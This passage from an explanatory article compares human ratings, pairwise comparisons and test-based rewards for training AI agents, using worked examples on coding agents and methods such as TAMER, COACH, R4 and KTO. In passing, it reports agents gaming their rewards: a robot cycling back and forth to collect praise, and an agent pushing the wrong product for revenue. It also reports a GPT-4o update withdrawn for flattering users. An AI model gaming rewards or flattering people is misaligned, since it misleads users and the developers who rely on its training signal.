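# Ratings and performance-derived rewards as training signals for populations of AI agents

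## What are ratings and performance-derived rewards?

Ratings and performance-derived rewards are signals that developers use to train AI agents or to choose among them. A rating is a person's or another AI model's judgement of a piece of an agent's work, expressed as a grade. A performance-derived reward is a number that a fixed rule computes from a measured result, such as how many software tests a program passes or whether a player won a game. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more of them.

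Rewards based on measured performance were traditionally the default. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a system designer defines the reward from measurements of the agent's performance, and that reward alone determines whether a decision was good. But in many applications, such as giving helpful answers, nobody can define success precisely, let alone measure it. Human feedback became the alternative, with people's judgements supplying the objective that the designer could not write down. Developers now use both, often on the same system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats training on preferences and training on checkable results as separate stages in making one language model.

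### A population of coding agents

Suppose a software firm runs twenty variants of a coding agent, a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code. Every variant gets the same bug report and the same repository (the project's stored code), and submits a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the bug. The firm runs 40 tests on each patch, and a reviewer reads the patch and grades it from 1 to 5. Variant A's patch passes 36 tests but gets a 2, because it fixes the bug by pasting the same block of code into nine places. Variant B's patch passes 30 tests and gets a 4.

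The agent here is the whole system that acts. Its policy is the rule by which it picks the next action given what it has seen so far, and in practice that rule is a neural network. One attempt, from bug report to patch, leaves a trajectory, the record of what the agent saw and did. A reward is a number that the agent receives for an action or for the attempt as a whole, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory $\tau$, often with a discount on later ones:

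$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If variant A takes 50 actions and its only reward is 36/40 = 0.9 at the last of them, its return with $\gamma = 1$ is 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is $0.9 \times 0.99^{49}$, or about 0.55, so a slow fix earns less than a quick one. In training language models on human preferences, as Lambert notes, developers usually skip the discount and give one reward to the whole response.

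If the twenty variants produce 10,000 patches a day and the reviewer grades only 100, the firm can train a separate model, called a reward model, on the 100 graded patches and use it to predict grades for the other 9,900.

Real populations are much like the one in this example. In *The View from Nowhere* (2026), each run lasted ten generations and produced two new coding agents per generation. Each new agent first attempted 10 screening tasks. Those that met a threshold attempted 50 more, and the score over all 60 decided which agent went to the final evaluation. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) proposes something similar to the example's reviewer. It grades patches against criteria written with access to the repository, because a team working on its own code cannot know in advance whether a change has tests or whether those tests cover it.

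### Grades, comparisons and measurements

A rating assigns one piece of behaviour a number on a fixed scale, whose length the designer chooses. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the whole numbers from 1 to 10. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) allows as few as two classes, "bad" and "good", so a thumbs-up button collects ratings just as a five-star form does.

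A pairwise comparison shows only which of two pieces of behaviour is better, or that they tie. The same kind of form can collect either a comparison or a rating. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The reviewer picks a single integer, as in a rating, but the integer shows how A compares with B and does not grade either one.

White and colleagues think comparisons discard too much information. Each one carries a single bit, leaves out how much better the winner was, and gives a person no way to report that A beats B but both are bad. An algorithm that learns only from comparisons therefore has no measure of how close it has come to what the user wants. Ratings lose information too, since two patches that both earned a 4 may differ in ways the reviewer would notice at once if they were side by side. But developers can turn ratings into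 comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one, as Lambert reports of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements. They can't recover ratings from comparisons alone, because however many patches the firm ranks, the rankings won't show whether the best one is any good.

*MAS-OPD* (2026) gives the simplest example of a performance-derived reward: a team of coding agents writes a program, and its reward is the fraction of a fixed set of tests that the program passes. *WEAVE* (2026) combines four weighted terms, all computed by running tests on the patch. Three add to the reward: the fraction of functional tests passed, credit for partial progress that respects the dependencies between parts of the task, and full resolution of the task. The fourth is a penalty for breaking tests that passed before the agent changed the code.

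People used judgement when they wrote the tests and chose the weights, but they did so before any agent submitted a patch, and the same rule then applies to every patch. A rating is a judgement of a particular patch, made after the agent submits it.

### Who, on what evidence, and when

Classifications of reward are useful, but they tend to mix what produces the signal with what it is based on. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) divides rewards into learned models, rule-based functions, and language models acting as judges. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, divides them by whether a deterministic program or a trained model returns the score.

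Whether a reward is a measurement does not depend simply on whether a person or a model produces it. A person who times a robot loading a dishwasher with a stopwatch is measuring its performance. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which developers train on solutions already marked correct or incorrect, and which then estimate whether a new solution will end in a correct answer. The labels need not reflect anyone's taste, but the model's score for a new patch is still a forecast of a measurement, with the errors of any learned model. The firm has no performance-derived reward until it runs the tests.

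Timing is a further matter. *VeriGate* (2026) distinguishes outcome rewards, a single number for the full trajectory, from process rewards, which score the intermediate steps. It describes outcome rewards as reliable where the checker is trustworthy but sparse, and learned process rewards as denser but open to bias. From there it is a short step to supposing that signals at the end are measured and signals along the way are judged. That would be a mistake. Some systems take their step rewards from AI judges and others from symbolic checkers that verify by rule, as *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out. Learned step rewards also come in both sorts: *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) traces early ones to human or AI feedback and a later group to models that predict the chance of eventual success. In the coding example all the combinations are possible:

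| | At each step | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person's assessment | The reviewer grades every edit | The reviewer grades the finished patch |
| An AI model's assessment | A judge model grades every edit | A judge model grades the finished patch |
| A measured result | A program reruns the tests after every edit | A program runs the tests on the finished patch |

The table still oversimplifies. *MAS-OPD* rewards every turn of an attempt with the same number, the fraction of tests that the submitted program passed, so the reward doesn't show which turn helped. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats the timing of human feedback as a spectrum from a single state or action, through segments and whole episodes, to an agent's behaviour in general.

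### Hard cases

One way to tell a judgement from a measurement is to ask whether two competent people, producing the signal independently, could disagree and both be right by their own standards. If they could, the signal is a judgement, but if a disagreement would show that one of them had made a mistake, it is a measurement.

A language model that checks answers against a key may be measuring or rating, depending on the question. When the key has "0.5" and the agent wrote "one half", two careful checkers cannot honestly disagree, so the model is measuring, though it can make mistakes. If the question calls for an essay and the key is a sample essay, the same model is rating. Some rewards for code are harder to classify. *CodeMidas* (2026) mentions SWE-RL, which rewards a patch for its similarity to a reference patch. A program computes the similarity, so no opinion is involved, but it measures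 resemblance rather than whether the bug is fixed. *CodeMidas* also mentions Agentic Rubrics, which scores patches against criteria grounded in the codebase without running any tests. A single criterion may come close to a plain question of fact, but the overall score is still an assessment.

User clicks are harder to classify. Metz and colleagues call feedback explicit when a person gives it deliberately, for instance with a button, and implicit when a system has to interpret something less direct. A click on a thumbs-down icon is an explicit rating, though they advise attention to how often a user clicks, since volunteered feedback tends to mark a very good or very bad response. A click on a link is behaviour from which someone has to infer a judgement. Whether it also measures performance depends on the task. Clicks are the intended result for an agent whose job is to bring visitors to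 a page, but for one whose job is to answer questions correctly, they are at best a hint that the user approved.

Revenue is also a performance-derived reward for an agent that sells boilers, because the buyer chooses a boiler and does not grade the agent that recommended it. It is a poor substitute for a rating of the advice, because an agent that talks a customer into the wrong boiler brings in as much revenue as one that recommends the right boiler.

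An audience vote on a debate between two agents is a pairwise comparison with many raters, because each vote is a judgement even though the counting is mechanical. The mean of ten thousand star grades is a rating for the same reason. The exception is when an agent's assigned task is to win votes, as in an experiment on persuasion, because the vote is then the outcome the experimenters set out to measure. Classifying a number as a rating or a measure of performance therefore requires knowing what the agent was supposed to do.

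### The other meaning of "rating"

Chess players also have ratings, and these are not grades that anyone awards. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the score of a player A against an opponent B changes after each game according to

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A), \qquad E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the players' current scores, $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is the result that the current scores predict, and $K$ sets the size of the step. A player on 1600 who meets one on 1400 has an expected result of about 0.76. With $K = 32$, a win adds about 8 points and a loss costs about 24.

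An Elo rating in chess is a performance measure despite its name, because it is calculated only from wins, draws and losses. If the firm pairs variants A and B on each bug, their Elo scores measure performance when the win goes to whichever passes more tests, but summarise judgements when the reviewer picks the better patch. Elo scores computed from votes on Arena, a public site where users compare two language models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie, also summarise pairwise judgements. It is safer to call the computed number an "Elo score" and keep "rating" for a judgement on an absolute scale.

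An Elo score measures an agent only relative to the others in its population. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every agent's score leaves every prediction unchanged. A high score means that an agent beats its rivals, but those rivals may all be writing bad patches.

### Three routes into a population

With a population of agents, developers can use a grade or a test result in three ways.

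The most direct way to use the signal is to give it to each agent as its reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Variant A would learn from either its 0.9 or its grade of 2, and the two would change its policy in rather different ways.

A second route is to use a reward model that all the agents share. The firm pools the judgements of all twenty variants' patches, trains one model on them, and uses that model to score whatever the variants do next. Kaufmann and colleagues see practical advantages in this separation, because developers can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning, test it separately, and train agents on attempts that nobody has labelled. Measured results can also be used to train the reward model. Lambert describes preference data in which the chosen answer is simply a correct one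 and the rejected answer an incorrect one. The drawback of sharing is that any mistake in the reward model affects all twenty variants.

On the third route, the signal determines which agents survive. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls the pattern "evaluate-and-select" when task outcomes influence which agents or lineages the developers keep, expand or test further. The rule may involve chance and need not pick a single winner. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), for example, describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents and repeatedly samples some of them as parents, which modify their own code to produce children. An agent's chance of selection rises with its performance score and falls with the number of working children it already has. An agent with $n$ working children gets a bonus of $1/(1+n)$, so an agent with three gets a quarter of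 the bonus of an agent with none. *Hyperagents* (2026) uses a similar rule. The score in such a rule need not come from tests, and a firm could use the reviewer's average grade instead.

Selection can raise a population's best score even when no agent learns anything from the signal. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) examined a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which a typical self-edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, yet the best agent reached a score of 0.50. In a comparison run without selection, where every working child replaced its parent regardless of score, the best score rose from 0.20 to 0.233 in 80 iterations. Simulations in which edits were no better than chance on average produced similar median best scores, 0.51 with selection and 0.24 without it. Some of the real edits may still have been well aimed, but selection among random changes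 would have been enough to produce the rise.

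## How does an agent learn from ratings?

A person can train an agent by watching it and pressing a button for "good" or "bad" after each action. Training often goes wrong if the agent treats these presses as rewards and tries to maximize their total. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) explains that this happens because people's feedback tends to contain loops of actions that the agent can repeat to keep earning reward. For example, if a trainer praises a robot for every step towards the door and forgets to scold it for stepping back, the robot earns most by walking back and forth.

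Researchers therefore looked for other ways to interpret the button presses, using two quantities from reinforcement learning. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of those action values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action.

### Feedback on single actions

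TAMER, an algorithm by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, treats feedback as an action value. As Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe it, TAMER assumes that the trainer has an ideal policy in mind and that the feedback $H(s,a)$ roughly equals the value of the action under that policy. The agent fits a model $\hat H$ to all the feedback so far by making the total squared error $E$ as small as possible:

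$$E = \sum_t \left(h_t - \hat H(s_t,a_t)\right)^2$$

where $h_t$ is the feedback that the trainer gave at step $t$. It then takes whichever action the model scores highest.

A TAMER agent doesn't plan ahead, because the trainer's ratings are supposed to account for later consequences already. TAMER also assumes that an action should get the same rating whichever agent takes it. If reproducing a bug before fixing it earns a novice agent an 8, it should earn an expert agent an 8 too.

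MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback in this way. They asked online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (reward). The dog followed a script. For the first two rounds it was either "bad" (walked straight through the green), "alright" (took a detour around the green) or "good" (took the shortest permitted route). In the third round, every dog took the detour. The first step of that round was the same for everyone, but the mean feedback on it was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

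MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people judge an action against what the agent usually does. Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage is positive when an action does better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative when it does worse. The dog experiment only partly supports the idea that people's feedback follows the advantage. When a dog always takes a detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, but people gave this case the lowest mean feedback, perhaps to punish the lack of progress. The experiment does show that the sign of the feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, which contradicts TAMER's assumption.

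Praise fades under COACH's interpretation, and a small example shows why. Suppose a coding agent facing a bug report can guess at a fix (worth 4), read the error log (worth 7) or reproduce the bug first (worth 10), and that these values stay fixed. A novice guesses 90% of the time and does each of the other things 5% of the time, so its state value is 0.90 × 4 + 0.05 × 7 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.45. An intermediate agent reads the log 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly, for a state value of 7. An expert reproduces the bug 90% of the time, for a state value of 9.55. A trainer who gave each action exactly its advantage would give these numbers:

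| Action | Value | To the novice | To the intermediate agent | To the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at a fix | 4 | −0.45 | −3.00 | −5.55 |
| Read the error log | 7 | +2.55 | 0.00 | −2.55 |
| Reproduce the bug | 10 | +5.55 | +3.00 | +0.45 |

As the agent learns to reproduce the bug every time, the state value approaches 10 and the praise for reproducing it approaches zero. A trainer praises a novice for reading the log but rebukes an expert for doing the same. This is a sensible way to teach because the feedback always points to the next improvement, and the trainer can stop once the agent has learned.

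Advantages are useless for ranking agents, however. The expert's advantage is only 0.45 for the same action that gave the novice 5.55. Averaging over all their actions doesn't help, because an agent's advantages, weighted by how often it takes each action, always sum to zero. For the novice, 0.90 × (−0.45) + 0.05 × 2.55 + 0.05 × 5.55 = 0, and the expert's average is also zero. If a firm compared its twenty variants by their mean advantage, any differences it found would be noise.

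COACH puts the feedback $f$ straight into the update of the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for how seldom the agent tries a rare action. People also react late, by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds has made between 6 and 24 more by then, so COACH credits the feedback to an earlier action and spreads some of it over the actions before that.

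MacGlashan and colleagues compared the algorithms on a small wheeled robot with a camera. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget. In one test, they used many rapid rewards to teach TAMER to stay still near a ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for doing so, it drove forward. Suppose TAMER's estimates after training were 10 for staying and 4 for driving. A single new reward of 1 pulls the estimate for staying towards 1, and it falls below the estimate for driving. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used the fading praise that COACH was designed for, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ordinary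 users would fare.

COACH also has problems when trainers give other kinds of feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds: the immediate reward of a step, whether the action matched the trainer's target policy, and the advantage. COACH ignores the discount on later rewards, so under the first two it can settle on a policy that pursues a distant reward when a nearer one is worth more after discounting. A corrected version, E-COACH, provably converges under all three, though possibly only to a local optimum. In a simulated grid world, E-COACH did well with each kind of feedback, whereas TAMER failed with immediate rewards and struggled with advantages.

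Real trainers don't say which kind of feedback they are giving. Zhang and colleagues report research in which some trainers mostly rewarded, some mostly punished and some did little of either. In that research, the experimenters also changed what a trainer's silence meant just by changing the instructions.

### Learning a reward model from grades

When people train an agent by pressing buttons, someone must be present for as long as the agent learns. Rating-based reinforcement learning, the method of White and colleagues, takes less of people's time. People grade short recordings of the agent's behavior, a reward model learns to match the grades, and the agent then trains on the reward model's output.

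Suppose the reviewer grades ten patches as "bad", "ok" or "good", with four, three and three in each class. The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a number to every action, and the discounted sum over an attempt $\sigma$ is its predicted return $\hat R(\sigma)$. These returns have no natural scale, so the method squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, using $m$ and $M$, the lowest and highest predicted returns among the graded attempts:

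$$\tilde R = \frac{\hat R(\sigma) - m}{M - m}$$

If the predictions run from −2 to 8, a patch with a predicted return of 3 gets a normalised return of 0.5.

The method then sets the boundaries between classes so that each class contains as many patches as the reviewer put in it. Suppose the ten normalised returns, in order, are 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.38, 0.42, 0.50, 0.66, 0.74, 0.90 and 1. The reviewer called four patches bad, so the first boundary goes halfway between the fourth and fifth returns, at 0.4. Three more were ok, so the next boundary goes halfway between the seventh and eighth, at 0.7. The four patches with the lowest predicted returns may not be the four the reviewer called bad, and training is meant to correct such mismatches.

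With boundaries $b_0 = 0$, $b_1 = 0.4$, $b_2 = 0.7$ and $b_3 = 1$, the method computes a product $d_i$ for each class $i$ from the attempt's normalised return, and turns the products into the probabilities $Q_i$ that the reviewer would choose each of the $n$ classes:

$$d_i = (\tilde R - b_i)(\tilde R - b_{i+1}), \qquad Q_i = \frac{e^{-k d_i}}{e^{-k d_0} + \dots + e^{-k d_{n-1}}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when the return lies between the two boundaries of the class, so that class gets the highest probability. For the patch at 0.5, with $k = 10$:

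| Class | Boundaries | Product | $e^{-10 \times \text{product}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 and 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Ok | 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02 | 1.22 | 0.56 |
| Good | 0.7 and 1 | (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The constant $k$ represents how consistent the developers think the reviewer is. With $k = 30$, the same patch would have probabilities of 0.11, 0.87 and 0.02.

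Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum, over all graded attempts, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the reviewer's actual grade. If the reviewer called this patch ok, the patch adds −ln 0.56, or about 0.59, to the loss. If the reviewer called it good, the patch adds 1.79, and the training algorithm adjusts $\hat r$ to raise the patch's return. A normalised return of 0.85 would bring the probability of "good" to 0.70 and the patch's loss down to 0.35. Once the reward model fits the grades, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use it to train the agent.

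Members of the same research group have since criticized the method. In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) argue that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, so that when a person gave a 4, predicting a 1 is penalized no more than predicting a 3. That is true of cross-entropy in general but much less so here, because the probabilities come from ordered boundaries. For a patch at 0.85, the loss is 1.25 if the reviewer said "ok" and 4.40 if the reviewer said "bad". Wu, White and colleagues add a second loss that treats the grade as a number to predict, and they report better agents on six simulated control tasks, though they used only computer-generated ratings.

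Grades can also shape the policy without passing through a reward model. In *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) keep the learned reward and add a term meant to push the agent away from behaviour in every class except the highest, and most strongly from behaviour in the lowest.

### The user study

White and colleagues recruited 20 people who had no experience with the tasks. Seven trained a simulated cheetah to run, seven trained a simulated swimmer, and six trained a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person did two 30-minute sessions in random order, rating single clips of one or two seconds as good or bad in one and choosing the better of two such clips in the other. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute in the rating session and made 8.7 comparisons a minute in the other. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on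 comparisons, or better. In questionnaires, people said comparing was more demanding and discouraging than rating, though they liked the two methods equally.

People rated one clip faster than they compared two. The gap was largest on the cheetah task, where clips were often nearly alike and a comparison took over twice as long as a rating. But each comparison covers two clips, so people who compared got through more clips a minute (17.4) than people who rated (14.03). The study used only two rating classes, so a rating carried at most one bit of information, the same as a comparison. It therefore did not test the claim that ratings carry more information than comparisons.

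The evidence on performance is limited. One cheetah run trained on ratings ended with a return below −10, while the other runs ended above zero and usually above 20. White and colleagues also averaged the three best participants for each method. This average favours ratings more clearly, but it selects people by their results. For the backflips, White and colleagues judged the videos themselves.

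More rating classes should carry more information, up to a point. One of the researchers rated the cheetah using every number of classes from 2 to 8, with three runs each, and the agents did better with 3 to 7 classes than with 2 or 8. With computer-generated ratings, more classes helped a simulated walker but hurt a simulated four-legged robot. White and colleagues also list weaknesses of the method: ratings pile up in a few classes, people's standards slip as they tire, and the reward model learns nothing about differences within a class.

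### Ranking without boundaries

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, keep the grades and discard the boundaries. At each training step their method, R4, takes one graded attempt from each class, predicts the return of each, and ranks the predictions from 0 upwards. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted rank $\rho_i$ and the grade $c_i$ of each of the $n$ attempts, with grades also numbered from 0:

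$$L = \frac{(\rho_0 - c_0)^2 + \dots + (\rho_{n-1} - c_{n-1})^2}{n}$$

Suppose the method draws an ok patch (grade 1), a good one (2) and a bad one (0), and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The model ranks the good patch correctly but swaps the other two, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump between whole numbers, leaving the training algorithm no slope to follow, so the method uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly. For predictions of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

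Kharyal and colleagues have two main objections to boundaries. First, boundaries tie the method to a fixed set of classes, whereas a ranking still works if a person adds a class halfway through or merges two. Second, boundaries push the returns of all attempts in a class towards the midpoint of its interval, though a reviewer who rates three patches "good" may not think they are equally good. The formula supports the second objection for middle classes but not for the outermost ones. In the worked case above, the probability of "ok" peaks at a return of 0.55, the midpoint of its interval. The probability of "good" is 0.70 at its midpoint of 0.85 and rises to 0.86 at a return of 1.

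They also prove that the reward models that minimise the ranking loss are exactly those that place every higher-graded attempt above every lower-graded one. The proof assumes that the grades follow a fixed hidden reward without error, that the model can represent that reward, and that the soft ranks are accurate enough. The guarantee covers only graded attempts, so a reward model that orders all of them correctly can still be wrong about a new one.

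Real grades contain errors, and Kharyal and colleagues show that the loss is then smallest when each attempt's rank equals its average grade. If people would grade a mediocre patch 0.9 on average and a good one 1.4, the method can still learn the right order even though individual reviewers often get it wrong, for much the same reason that averaging over raters helps. It fails to learn the right order if the worse attempt has the higher average grade.

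The dog experiment suggests how that could happen. A reviewer who has seen only broken patches may give a 4 to one that passes 15 of 40 tests. A month later, used to better work, the same reviewer may give a 3 to one that passes 30. If the firm pools the two grades, the reward model learns to prefer the worse patch, and collecting more grades in the same way won't correct it. The same thing can happen within a day if the reviewer grades each of the twenty variants relative to that variant's usual work. COACH is designed to use such shifts, but a reward model trained on pooled grades needs them to be given against a fixed standard.

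Kharyal and colleagues know that people recalibrate, and in their simulations they merged and added classes as the agent improved. Their study with people avoided the problem because participants graded a fixed set of recordings and no agent was learning. Of the eight participants, seven graded a robot arm reaching for a target and six graded a hopper, with some grading both. Participants chose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 classes. They could skip a clip, or extend the scale downwards if they saw a worse one. Some classes contained only one clip.

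Kharyal and colleagues then trained reward models on 100 grades from each person, using either their own ranking loss or the loss from White and colleagues. The ranking loss gave an average final return of 1,410 against 724 on the hopper task, and −27.65 against −44.62 on the arm task (higher is better). Both differences were statistically significant. Part of the gap may come from letting people choose their own grading scale, since the older method works best within a limited range of classes and has trouble when a class is nearly empty. But people do grade that way when they can choose the scale, so a method that handles such grades has a practical advantage.

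### Ratings or comparisons?

The usual model for learning from comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues set it out, makes the chance that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B depend on the difference between their returns:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If two patches have returns of 3 and 2, the chance that the reviewer prefers the first is about 0.73. As with Elo scores, only the difference counts, so the overall level of quality stays unknown. For the same reason, a reviewer's harsh mood doesn't affect the comparison, because it lowers both patches' scores equally.

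In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) cite earlier experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and made them more consistently. They write that this is partly because absolute judgements require a grader to keep a scale in mind, and the scale drifts.

This seems to contradict the questionnaires of White and colleagues, in which people found comparing harder than rating. Both findings may well be right, because that study asked people only to rate clips as good or bad, and the clips were so short and similar that choosing between them was tedious. With a ten-point scale, or with long patches that differ in several ways, rating could easily be harder than comparing. None of these studies had the same people both grade long pieces of work on a fine scale and compare them.

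Ratings take much less time than comparisons when there are many items to sort. The firm can grade 100 patches with 100 ratings, but ranking them fully by pairwise comparison takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case, however the pairs are chosen. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, the ratings would take about 7 minutes and the comparisons about an hour. However, the ratings only sort the patches into a few groups, and the order within each group remains unknown.

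Kharyal and colleagues also compared their method with three algorithms that learn from comparisons, on six simulated tasks. It learned significantly faster than every other method, including that of White and colleagues, on three tasks, and reached a higher final return on four. They allowed as many comparisons as ratings, so the comparison algorithms had twice as many clips to draw on, but still did no better. However, the simulated grader never tired or changed its standards, and comparisons are supposed to protect against those faults.

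White and colleagues suggest using ratings early, to learn roughly what good behaviour is, and comparisons later, to distinguish between attempts that earned the same rating. This looks like the best use of a reviewer's time for a population of agents, because ratings can identify the few good variants among the twenty and comparisons can then distinguish between them.

### Grades and thumbs for language models

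Language models learn from ratings in similar ways, with a written response in place of a clip. HelpSteer, a dataset that the chip maker Nvidia published in 2023, contains about 37,000 responses, each graded from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia first used the grades as instructions, training a model to write a response given a prompt and a list of grades. A user could then ask for a helpfulness of 4 and a verbosity of 1.

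Developers can also use the grades to train a reward model by regression. The model predicts each grade as a number, and training reduces the squared error. The reward is a weighted sum of the predictions. For example, a response with predicted grades of 3.5 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 3 for verbosity has a reward of 2.65 if the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2. Developers can change the weights without collecting new grades, but someone still has to decide how much correctness to trade for a shorter answer.

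*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), also from Nvidia, is one of the few direct tests of grades against comparisons in language models. Its researchers collected both for the same responses. Reward models trained on either one scored similarly on a standard benchmark, and the best result came from training first on grades and then on comparisons, much as White and colleagues had proposed for robots.

Most users will not grade five attributes, but some will click a thumb. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO, 2024) for such data. It needs no separate reward model. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, it computes how much more likely the model has become to write that response since training began:

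$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. It compares $r$ with a reference point $z$, an estimate of how far the model has moved on average. Training then maximises

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z)) & \text{after a thumbs up} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z - r)) & \text{after a thumbs down} \end{cases}$$

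where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets its steepness, and the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let the developer correct for having many more thumbs of one kind. Suppose the model has become twice as likely to write a response, so that $r = 0.69$, with $z = 0.1$ and both $\beta$ and the weights set to 1. After a thumbs up $v$ is 0.64, and training pushes $r$ higher. After a thumbs down it is 0.36, and training pushes $r$ lower. The curve flattens at both ends, so a response that is already far from the reference point has little further effect. This limits the damage from a mistaken click, though it can also mean that the model ignores a correct click on a hard case.

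Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation, a widely used method that trains on comparisons, in models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Much of their data began as comparisons, which they split into a thumbs up for the winner and a thumbs down for the loser. These ratings are cleaner than the ones users volunteer, so the result is better evidence that the algorithm works than that user ratings are good training data.

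Language models that learn from people's judgements are still more often trained on comparisons than on grades. Even datasets of grades are often converted into pairs, as with UltraFeedback, and Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected comparisons where the first HelpSteer had collected grades. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are nonetheless used commercially. In May 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had added them to the reward signal for an update of GPT-4o. It had withdrawn the update within days because the model flattered its users.

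## How is a reward computed from task performance?

To train agents on their results, developers need a verifier, a program or model that checks each result against a test or known answer and returns a number as the reward. Researchers call this training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is now a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming.

### Answers, tests, games and quantities

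The simplest rule is exact match. The verifier extracts the agent's final answer and returns 1 if it matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. It usually converts both answers to a standard form first, because comparing characters alone would reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2".

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs. Developers have to decide how much reward to give a program that passes only some of the tests. Variant A's patch passed 36 of 40 tests, so it gets 0.9 if the reward is the fraction of tests passed and 0 if the reward requires all 40. The fraction shows how close a patch came to passing every test, but it also gives 0.975 to a patch that fails only the test for the reported bug.

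In games, the reward is commonly 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The result is easy to verify, but it depends on the opponent's strength. An agent that trains against copies of itself wins about half of its decisive games however good it becomes, so its average reward can stay flat while its play improves.

Quantities such as speed and profit have units, so a rule must convert them into a reward. If a program took 12 seconds and the agent's version takes 8, the reward might be the speed-up, 12/8 = 1.5, or 0 if the agent's version gives wrong output. Chance also affects these quantities, so developers have reason to average repeated measurements. For example, a program runs slower on a busy machine, and a sales agent can have a good month because a competitor closed.

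### One GRPO update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns rewards into a learning update by comparing several attempts at the same task. Like COACH, it works with advantages, but it estimates them from the rewards and not from a trainer's feedback. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ is its standard deviation.

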